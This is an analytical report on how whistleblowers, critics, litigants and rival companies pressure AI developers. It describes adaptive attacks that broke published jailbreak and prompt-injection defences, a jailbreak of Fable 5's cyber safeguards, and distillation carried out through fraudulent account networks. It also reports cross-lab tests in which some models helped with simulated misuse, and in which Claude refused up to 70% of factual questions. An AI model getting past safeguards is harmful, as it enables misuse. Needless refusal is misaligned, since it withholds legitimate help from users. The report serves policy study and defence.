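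New York's law is broader in some respects. It protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of danger to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general invited AI workers to send confidential reports through a secure website, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

The federal bill would apply a similar standard nationwide. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the House and a Senate committee had each approved a version of that bill by mid-October. The amendment will help whistleblowers only if the final text includes it.

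Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would combine whistleblower protection with a three-year limit on state AI laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of this limit. In a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), whistleblower groups had already argued that Congress should never take away states' power to regulate in exchange for federal whistleblower protection.

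The EU's channel is open to the widest group. Employees, contractors and suppliers can write in any EU language and stay anonymous even while answering investigators' questions. They should get confirmation within seven working days and an account of any follow-up within three to six months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026, the day the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

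However, most leading developers are American. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by AIWI, explains that someone in California can use the channel but gets no EU protection from retaliation. AIWI supports AI whistleblowers and gave some advice on the channel's design. A report may also lead only to a conversation at first, because the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

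These laws would have done little to protect the people behind the two document leaks that changed the most. SB 53 now bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general, but it does not protect employees who talk to Vox or Reuters. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that protection should depend on the warning, not on who receives it. EU law partly meets that standard, since it can protect people who go public after official channels have failed or when the public faces imminent danger.

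Lawmakers have good reason to be cautious about going further. A journalist is not bound to keep dangerous technical details secret, and a law that protected every disclosure might protect someone who published a model's weights. But lawmakers could protect the disclosure of rules, contracts and ignored warnings without protecting the release of weights or working attacks.

### Do leaks make companies more secretive?

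Critics of leaking argue that companies respond by writing less down and telling fewer employees about their work. Meta's history gives this some support. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave thousands of internal documents to regulators and the press. Meta, still called Facebook at the time, then restricted access to some internal discussion groups about safety. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported claims by current and former employees that Meta's lawyers had since screened, and sometimes blocked, research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. If the employees are right, the leak led Meta to forgo research that might have protected an unknown number of children.

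Other companies became more open, at least about their rules. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in the months after the dispute over its exit agreements. Meta has promised to publish a description of how it intends its most advanced models to behave, but had not done so when the Future of Life Institute assessed it. These documents are a poor substitute for leaked ones because companies choose what goes into them.

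The index also found no public record of leaks or whistleblower cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, yet none of the three publishes its system prompts or a whistleblowing policy. They scored between 0 and 0.5 out of 10 for the quality of their policies, compared with 5.4 for OpenAI. This suggests that leaks are not the main cause of secrecy, but three companies are too few to settle the question, and reporters in the United States may pay them less attention.

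Some secrecy is also desirable. A company that guards its weights more closely after a leak is protecting the public as well as its business. The case for secrecy is strongest for safety research and internal debate, where the people who would notice a problem first may stay quiet for fear of the press. A confidential route to a regulator reduces that fear, though it can hide the problem from everyone else. SB 53 exempts whistleblowers' reports from California's public-records law (LegiScan, *CA SB53*). From January 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of these reports each year (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*).

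## Hostile critics, litigants and researchers who break published defences

Critics with no inside information can still change what a company does. They can test its published claims, if they are precise enough to check, or make a failure expensive by suing over it.

### Breaking a defence to test it

Machine-learning researchers consider a defence robust only after someone who knows exactly how it works has tried hard to beat it and failed. Cryptographers have assumed an informed attacker since the 19th century. In machine learning, the rule grew out of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as photographs, that someone has altered slightly so that a model misidentifies them.

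*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) is the usual reference. It examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all of which were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of them disrupted the calculations that standard attacks rely on but did not make the model much harder to fool. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks and beat six of the seven completely and the other partly. Carlini and Wagner had already broken ten methods of detecting altered inputs the year before.

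The 2018 paper also gave researchers warning signs to look for in their own tests. For example, an attacker who can change a picture without limit should always succeed. If the test attack fails even then, the attack is faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

One defence held up. Its inventors trained the model on attacks that they kept improving during training. The model still classified 47% of attacked images correctly on a standard set of small photographs, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute the inventors' claims about the defence. Other researchers therefore learned which approach was worth building on and which ones to drop.

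In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers mostly tested new defences for language models on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, and that standards were lower than they had been for image models a decade earlier. They tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email, to turn the model against its user.

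All 12 defences failed. Most failed more than 90% of the time, although the inventors of most had reported failure rates close to zero. One defence with a reported failure rate of 2% failed 96% of the time against an attack designed for it. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who together beat every defence on a selected set of cases. An automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same cases.

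These attackers had plenty of computing power, and in some tests they could see a filter's score for how suspicious each attempt was, advantages a criminal usually lacks. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be beaten at all, not how much effort it would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are more worrying for developers who train models on collected jailbreaks, because the three defences built on known attacks failed as badly as the rest.

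These researchers were not enemies of the AI companies. Nasr worked at OpenAI, Carlini at Anthropic and several of the others at Google DeepMind, and one of the filters they beat was a Google product. But they were trying to make the defences fail, whereas the inventors had reason to hope the defences would succeed. A neutral auditor with the same instructions and resources could have done as well, though one who ran a standard checklist would have repeated the original mistake.

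### Disputes over how dangerous a model is

Critics also challenge companies that describe their own models as dangerous. An exaggerated warning can be good publicity for the model and can lead defenders to spend money in the wrong place.

An early dispute of this kind concerned GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for disinformation, and several researchers accused the company of seeking attention. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages while outside partners studied them. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public. By November, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model. The sceptics were largely right about GPT-2, but the evidence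 came from a staged release that OpenAI had planned before the complaints.

The argument over Claude Mythos concerned a much more capable system. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in a restricted release called Project Glasswing. The company reported that the model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its previous flagship model.

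In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie compared Anthropic's published results to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that security contractors agreed with its model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but not how often the model had flagged flaws that did not exist. A tool that produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them. Schneier and Lie did not accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but they wanted independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures and funded access for academics.

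In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted someone who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not test the model. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin responded to criticism that his explainer had been too alarmist and said he was "50/50" on the question.

Better evidence came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which had tested AI hacking since 2023. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, described the model as a step up, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the tests could not establish whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems.

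In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates two abilities that much of the argument had run together:

| | Writing attacks for known flaws | Finding new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a leap | About seven months ahead of trend across some fifteen tests (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) | Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 average |
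| Reason for doubt | Some tests were too easy to separate the best models | Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits, so spending rose too |
| Epoch AI's conclusion | A large improvement | Very capable, but unclear how much better than earlier models |

The sceptics were partly right about the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws. The security company AISLE showed that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had advertised. The maintainers of curl, which is heavily audited, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos. Some sceptics were understandably wrong about its ability to write attacks. They thought OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as good, but some of the published scores came from an early version of Mythos that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

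Epoch AI wrote its review in response to this argument, so the critics deserve some credit for it. The British tests, which corrected the mistake about the two versions, would probably have happened anyway. Neither the review nor the tests supplied the overall false-alarm rate that Schneier and Lie had asked for. Only Anthropic could easily have provided it, and public criticism did not oblige it to.

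### Critics who think safety research has failed

Some critics reject the whole effort. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, had worked for two decades on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. In January 2024 it said this research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and shifted to policy and public communication.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can choose or even read a system's goals. They compare present methods to alchemy. They also argue that developers can't learn from tests on weak systems how a system will behave once it can overpower the people testing it, and that a mistake at that point would leave nobody to correct it.

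Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models from human feedback, had answered an earlier version of this argument in 2022. He agreed that the first attempt with a sufficiently powerful system has to work, but he thought researchers could still learn from earlier failures, because weaker systems may show milder forms of the same problems and may also help with the research.

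The broken defences support the charge that safety methods often do much less than their inventors believe. But researchers discovered this on systems that could not overpower anyone, which is the kind of learning Christiano had in mind. The main disagreement is whether such lessons carry over to far more capable systems, and tests on weaker models can't settle that. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of those more capable systems, so no safeguard added by a company would meet their objection. Whether or not they are right, their criticism is therefore less likely to lead to a specific fix than a complaint about one filter.

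### Lawsuits over chatbots and deaths

A lawsuit can impose costs on a company that a critical article can't. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. They alleged that the chatbot had isolated him from his family and encouraged him to harm himself. According to Fortune (2025), they also alleged that OpenAI's systems had detected how serious the conversations were but had not ended them.

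In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, the parents accuse OpenAI of negligence and treat ChatGPT as a defectively designed product. That legal theory matters for safety because it focuses on choices OpenAI could have made differently, such as when ChatGPT should end a conversation.

OpenAI denied responsibility. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's defence that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

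On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ThePrint reported that the company soon announced controls that let parents limit how teenagers use ChatGPT, and alerts for parents if a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI also developed a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter rules if so, though an adult it mistakes for a child may have to prove their age.

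No court had ordered any of this. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, also acted without a court order when it stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. A mother had sued the company in 2024 after her son's death, and the case was still pending. The judge had let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that constitutional free-speech protection covered its chatbots' output, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). That ruling made a trial, and damages, a realistic prospect.

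The Raine case probably led OpenAI to introduce its controls sooner and influenced their design. The distress alerts, in particular, directly address what the family said had gone wrong. But the leak of Meta's chatbot rules, less than two weeks earlier, had already put AI companies under pressure over children's safety.

An auditor could have held many long conversations with the model, found that its safeguards weaken in them, and measured how often this happens, which a single case cannot show. Ideally, someone would have done this before a child died. But an auditor would not have had Adam's conversations, and could not have made OpenAI pay damages for ignoring the result.

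In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May. His former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to stalk and threaten her. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes her lawsuit's allegation that OpenAI's automated system flagged him in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated his account, but that a member of the safety team decided this was a mistake and restored it. She later reported him to OpenAI herself and says the company did nothing.

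OpenAI had already agreed to suspend the accounts, so the order only stopped it from reversing that decision. This gave some protection to a woman who said the company had changed its mind before. However, if her account is right, the automated check worked and the human review failed, and the order did not require OpenAI to change how it reviews such cases.

*Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that the order also raised a free-speech problem. OpenAI may drop a user, but here a court restricted someone who was not a party to the case and had no chance to object.

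In the same month a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In June Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in a *Complaint* (2026) that begins by disputing the company's page about parental controls. In October the campaign group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and some of the events may predate the new controls, so the number of suits is a poor measure of whether the controls work. However, introducing the controls did not end OpenAI's legal risk.

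### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, gave it $38 million and left its board in 2018 after failing to get control. He sued in 2024, accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. By then he owned a competitor, xAI. Musk wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and its investor Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lawyer calling the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor".

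Former insiders testified under oath at the trial in spring 2026. Mira Murati, once OpenAI's chief technology officer, said Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Natasha McCauley, a former director, said the board had doubted whether it could trust what Altman told it. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety, described how OpenAI broke up two teams that studied the risks of advanced AI, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

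Much of this had already appeared in the press, but lawyers could now cross-examine the people involved. Some of the testimony also complicated Musk's case. The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports that Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. Altman testified that Musk had sought control of OpenAI and wanted to profit from it. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that neither side had given a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

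On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. The jury did not rule on the accusations themselves (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The verdict required no change at OpenAI, but state officials had already obtained some. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities, secured commitments from OpenAI in return for not opposing its new corporate structure. One commitment allows a safety committee of the non-profit to halt the release of a model. Musk's lawsuit had drawn attention to the restructuring and may have strengthened the attorneys general's position, but they had their own legal powers and, unlike Musk, no competing product to sell. In this case neutral supervision did more for safety than a hostile rival's lawsuit, though only the lawsuit produced weeks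 of public testimony.

### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI also used the Musk case to demand documents from its critics. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. The small non-profit had filed a brief against OpenAI's restructuring. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages about California's SB 53, then still a bill. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called The Midas Project, also received a subpoena and said his group then found it very hard to buy insurance.

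Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. That was a fair question to ask Encode, which had intervened in the case, and Encode answered that Musk did not fund it. It is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

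Subpoenas put the most pressure on critics who have no commercial reason to attack the company, because a group with a handful of staff can't afford to answer as many as Musk could.

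## Rivals: reports, copying and competition over safeguards

Unlike most critics, rival companies have staff who understand AI models in detail, money for long tests, and access to cabinet secretaries. They also stand to gain when a competitor's product gets worse or disappears. In June 2026 a report by researchers at Amazon led the US government to act against Anthropic, which then withdrew its best public model for more than two weeks.

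### How Fable 5 went offline

Claude Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so safeguards are the main difference between what the public can do with Fable and what Anthropic's trusted partners can do with Mythos.

Amazon was Anthropic's rival, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in the company and sells access to Claude through its cloud service. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that after Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

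| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic withdraws both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

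The order required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. US officials can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

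Nobody has shown that Amazon acted out of rivalry. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic and a distributor of its models, so it loses money when Anthropic has less to sell.

### What the report showed

The researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried less capable models on the same material. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Anthropic also tested eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

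Two outside specialists who read the research saw little danger in it. Anthropic had asked for the opinion of Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's bug bounties and now runs Luta Security. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used software with flaws that were already known or that they had planted themselves, and needed several manual steps to get their results. She considered the requests ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, saw "some valid findings but no unique capabilities" that could justify the government's reaction, TechSpot (2026) reported.

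The comparison with weaker models is only partly reassuring, because a test on known and planted flaws can't show whether the same technique would also have unlocked Fable's ability to find much harder ones. Anthropic, which had the best access to the evidence but also the most to lose from any other finding, concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

Part of the disagreement comes from what Anthropic most wants to block. It tries to stop Fable from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. It considers finding easier flaws low-risk, and blocks much of that work only as a safety margin. By this standard, Amazon's researchers had bypassed only the safety margin. An official who heard that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model with Mythos's abilities could easily have imagined a more serious breach.

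### The government's case

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. As Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his argument, Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a bypass minor if it let people use that weapon. The National Security Agency examined Amazon's findings and concluded that users could remove the guardrails, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

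The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government had presented only verbal evidence.

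Both accounts can be true. Anthropic evidently declined to withdraw the model voluntarily because it thought the finding was minor. It is less clear whether it also refused to fix the flaw. Nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, and Anthropic did not announce one until the end of the month. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that there would have been no order if it had started on a fix or paused access.

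Officials had concerns beyond Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite The Washington Post's reporting that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned this in their conversations about the jailbreak. The administration was in a separate dispute with the company over military use of its models, though Sacks denied any connection.

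In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official gave another condition for lifting the order, saying that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences. A new classifier at Anthropic would not help meet that condition. Amazon's report therefore seems to have triggered an intervention that parts of the government already wanted, and the government might have imposed some restriction without the report.

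### The security executives' letter

On 14 June a group of cybersecurity executives and experts published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Bracy counted nearly 80 signatories, while SecurityWeek reported more than 100, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia. The signatories wrote that Anthropic's models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of them used other models for the same work every day. They thought it dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason, since Chinese models with published weights were only months behind. They also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing such risks in future.

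The signatories were well placed to judge how much defenders need these tools, but they knew less about the jailbreak because most had not read Amazon's report. If Fable is not much better than other models, as they argue, attackers gain little from a jailbreak, but defenders also lose little when Fable becomes unavailable. Anthropic makes stronger claims for its technology than the signatories do, describing Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model.

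The letter is more convincing about Mythos than about Fable. The Mythos partners were vetted organisations working on defence, and they had never depended on Fable's safeguards. The order cut these partners off even though a way around those safeguards was no reason to do so.

### What changed

| Change | What Anthropic did or promised | Likely without the suspension? |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, with more false alarms in routine coding | Uncertain, since Anthropic thought the finding minor |
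| Government testing | Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the old and new safeguards | Partly, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years |
| Earlier access | Designated agencies will get future models and their safeguards before a broad release | Probably in some form, since an executive order of 2 June already encouraged it |
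| Reporting channel | Anyone can submit a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5, and a team will watch the main channels day and night | Probably later, if at all |

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, the government researchers at CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

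The classifier is the most direct result and probably the least valuable. Tom's Hardware points out that it recognises the reported kind of request but leaves Fable's underlying ability unchanged. It then passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker who wanted what Amazon's researchers obtained would lose very little.

Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong if blocking the technique counts as a fix, but right that the model would become worse for honest users. Some of that effect was temporary. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it said some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions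 per session.

### Did the suspension make anyone safer?

Amazon's report and the government's order were separate acts with different net effects. The private report to Anthropic did almost no harm, since it encouraged nobody to attack anything, and it gave the company an example to train against. It probably prevented little harm, because weaker models offered the same help, so the report on its own did a little good but led to some false alarms.

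The order did far more harm. Every user lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back after 14 days, but foreign partners waited longer, and any flaws they would have found in that time stayed unfixed.

The order may also have encouraged harmful behaviour. Other companies have now seen that calling Washington can get a competitor's product taken off the market. At least five companies besides Amazon had contacted officials before the shutdown, although their reasons are not public. In Nolan's article, Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. Politicians in France and Britain treated the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI. Customers who leave for that reason won't necessarily choose a model with better safeguards.

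The new reporting channel and earlier government access could offset this by one day stopping a much worse jailbreak. Suppose, with invented figures, that the suspension cost users $200 million in lost work and delayed repairs, and that a serious jailbreak in criminal hands would cost $2 billion. The reforms the suspension produced would have to lower the chance of such a jailbreak by ten percentage points to make up for the loss, not counting any reforms Anthropic would have made anyway.

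The best argument for the government is that it had to decide quickly. Anthropic had said for months that Mythos was too dangerous for the general public, and now a company Anthropic trusted as a partner was reporting a way around the safeguards. If the report had described a universal jailbreak, waiting two weeks for tests could have been reckless. That justifies briefly pausing Fable while specialists read the report, but it is a weaker justification for a broad order that also covered Mythos and lasted 18 days.

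The order also gave other developers little guidance on what they must do. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the affair showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the export laws with publicly accessible AI systems in mind. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

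The company still had strong reasons to settle. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that it was preparing to go public, and that investors would not like a product the government could turn off at will. This pressure probably did more to secure the promises of closer cooperation than the contents of Amazon's report did.

### Copying through fake accounts

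Suspected Chinese access to Mythos worried officials partly because someone might copy the model. The usual method is distillation, training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but the leading American companies forbid competitors to copy their models this way.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model: over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

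Copying is hard to spot in a single account. The figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. According to Anthropic, the copiers also bought access through resellers who ran large networks of accounts and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

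Anthropic therefore built classifiers and other detectors that look for patterns across many accounts, such as a flood of similar requests about a few commercially valuable skills, or repeated attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning. It tightened checks on the account types that copiers had abused most, including those for education, security research and start-ups. It also shared technical details with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* mentions that Fable 5 launched with safeguards against distillation, and *What’s inside Anthropic Claude Fable, Mythos 5.1* (Nusca, 2026) lists "anti-distillation mechanisms" among the features of Fable 5's successor.

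Anthropic describes copying as a safety problem because the copier can reproduce a model's abilities without its safeguards. Safety classifiers run on the developer's computers, so distillation doesn't reproduce them. A copier can also remove refusals from the training data.

This is a reasonable concern, but Anthropic also has a business to protect. It used the accusations to argue for the tighter controls on chip exports to China that it already favoured. Outsiders could not check its evidence, and the scale of the copying doesn't show how much each developer gained from it. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a small training set, so their effect on its models may have been modest.

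The new detectors could still be useful against criminals, who also spread their work over many accounts so that no single one looks suspicious. A system that connects a copier's accounts may be able to connect theirs.

Defending against copying can make a developer less open. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one of its motives. Hiding the full text makes distillation harder, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking it for signs of deception or error.

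Developers have a similar reason to keep the safeguards themselves secret. When Fable 5 launched, some of its safeguards, separate from those for cybersecurity and biology, acted on requests without notifying the user. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that attackers can probe visible safeguards, which therefore have to be more robust and take longer to build. Within two days of the launch, the company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. Honest customers need to know when a safeguard has changed an answer, even though copiers can use the same information to adjust.

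### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rivals can also agree to look for each other's flaws. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards switched off. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing than Claude to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and weapons. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in most of the same tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did worse than o3 on some jailbreak tests. In one test of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions, which kept false answers rare.

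Competitors are useful testers because they bring tests that the developer has not already used to improve its model. If a company runs the same tests on every version, its models may score better on them without becoming much safer. Competitors also understand the technology well enough to notice behaviour that a general auditor might miss.

It is hard to find a specific fix that resulted from the exercise. OpenAI said that GPT-5 improved on several of the weaknesses, but it released GPT-5 on 7 August, only weeks after the tests, so most of the work on it must have been complete by the time of the tests. The exercise probably did more to show that competitors could examine each other's models without giving away important secrets.

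The two companies remained commercial rivals in the meantime. At the start of August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic promised to keep allowing access for safety testing. Each company depended on the other's consent, and either could have withdrawn from a second round if the first had gone badly. Amazon needed no such consent in 2026, which made its report harder to suppress. But the 2025 exercise exposed flaws in several models while users kept access to all of them.

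### Competition as a reason to loosen

A rival that releases a model with fewer safeguards can also lead a company to weaken its own. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for handling the most serious risks from its models. The April 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks in the outside world have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. However, OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met these conditions, at a time when it may be losing customers to that competitor.

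The clause is based on the same counterfactual reasoning that helps in judging a jailbreak. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, blocking it in another prevents little harm. Anthropic argued similarly in June 2026 that weaker public models could do what Amazon's researchers had made Fable do.

The argument becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Suppose two companies' models can both help a criminal build the same weapon, and neither has safeguards. Each company can truthfully say that adding safeguards to its own model would make no difference, because the criminal would use the other one. But safeguards on both models would stop him. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to what the industry as a whole should do.

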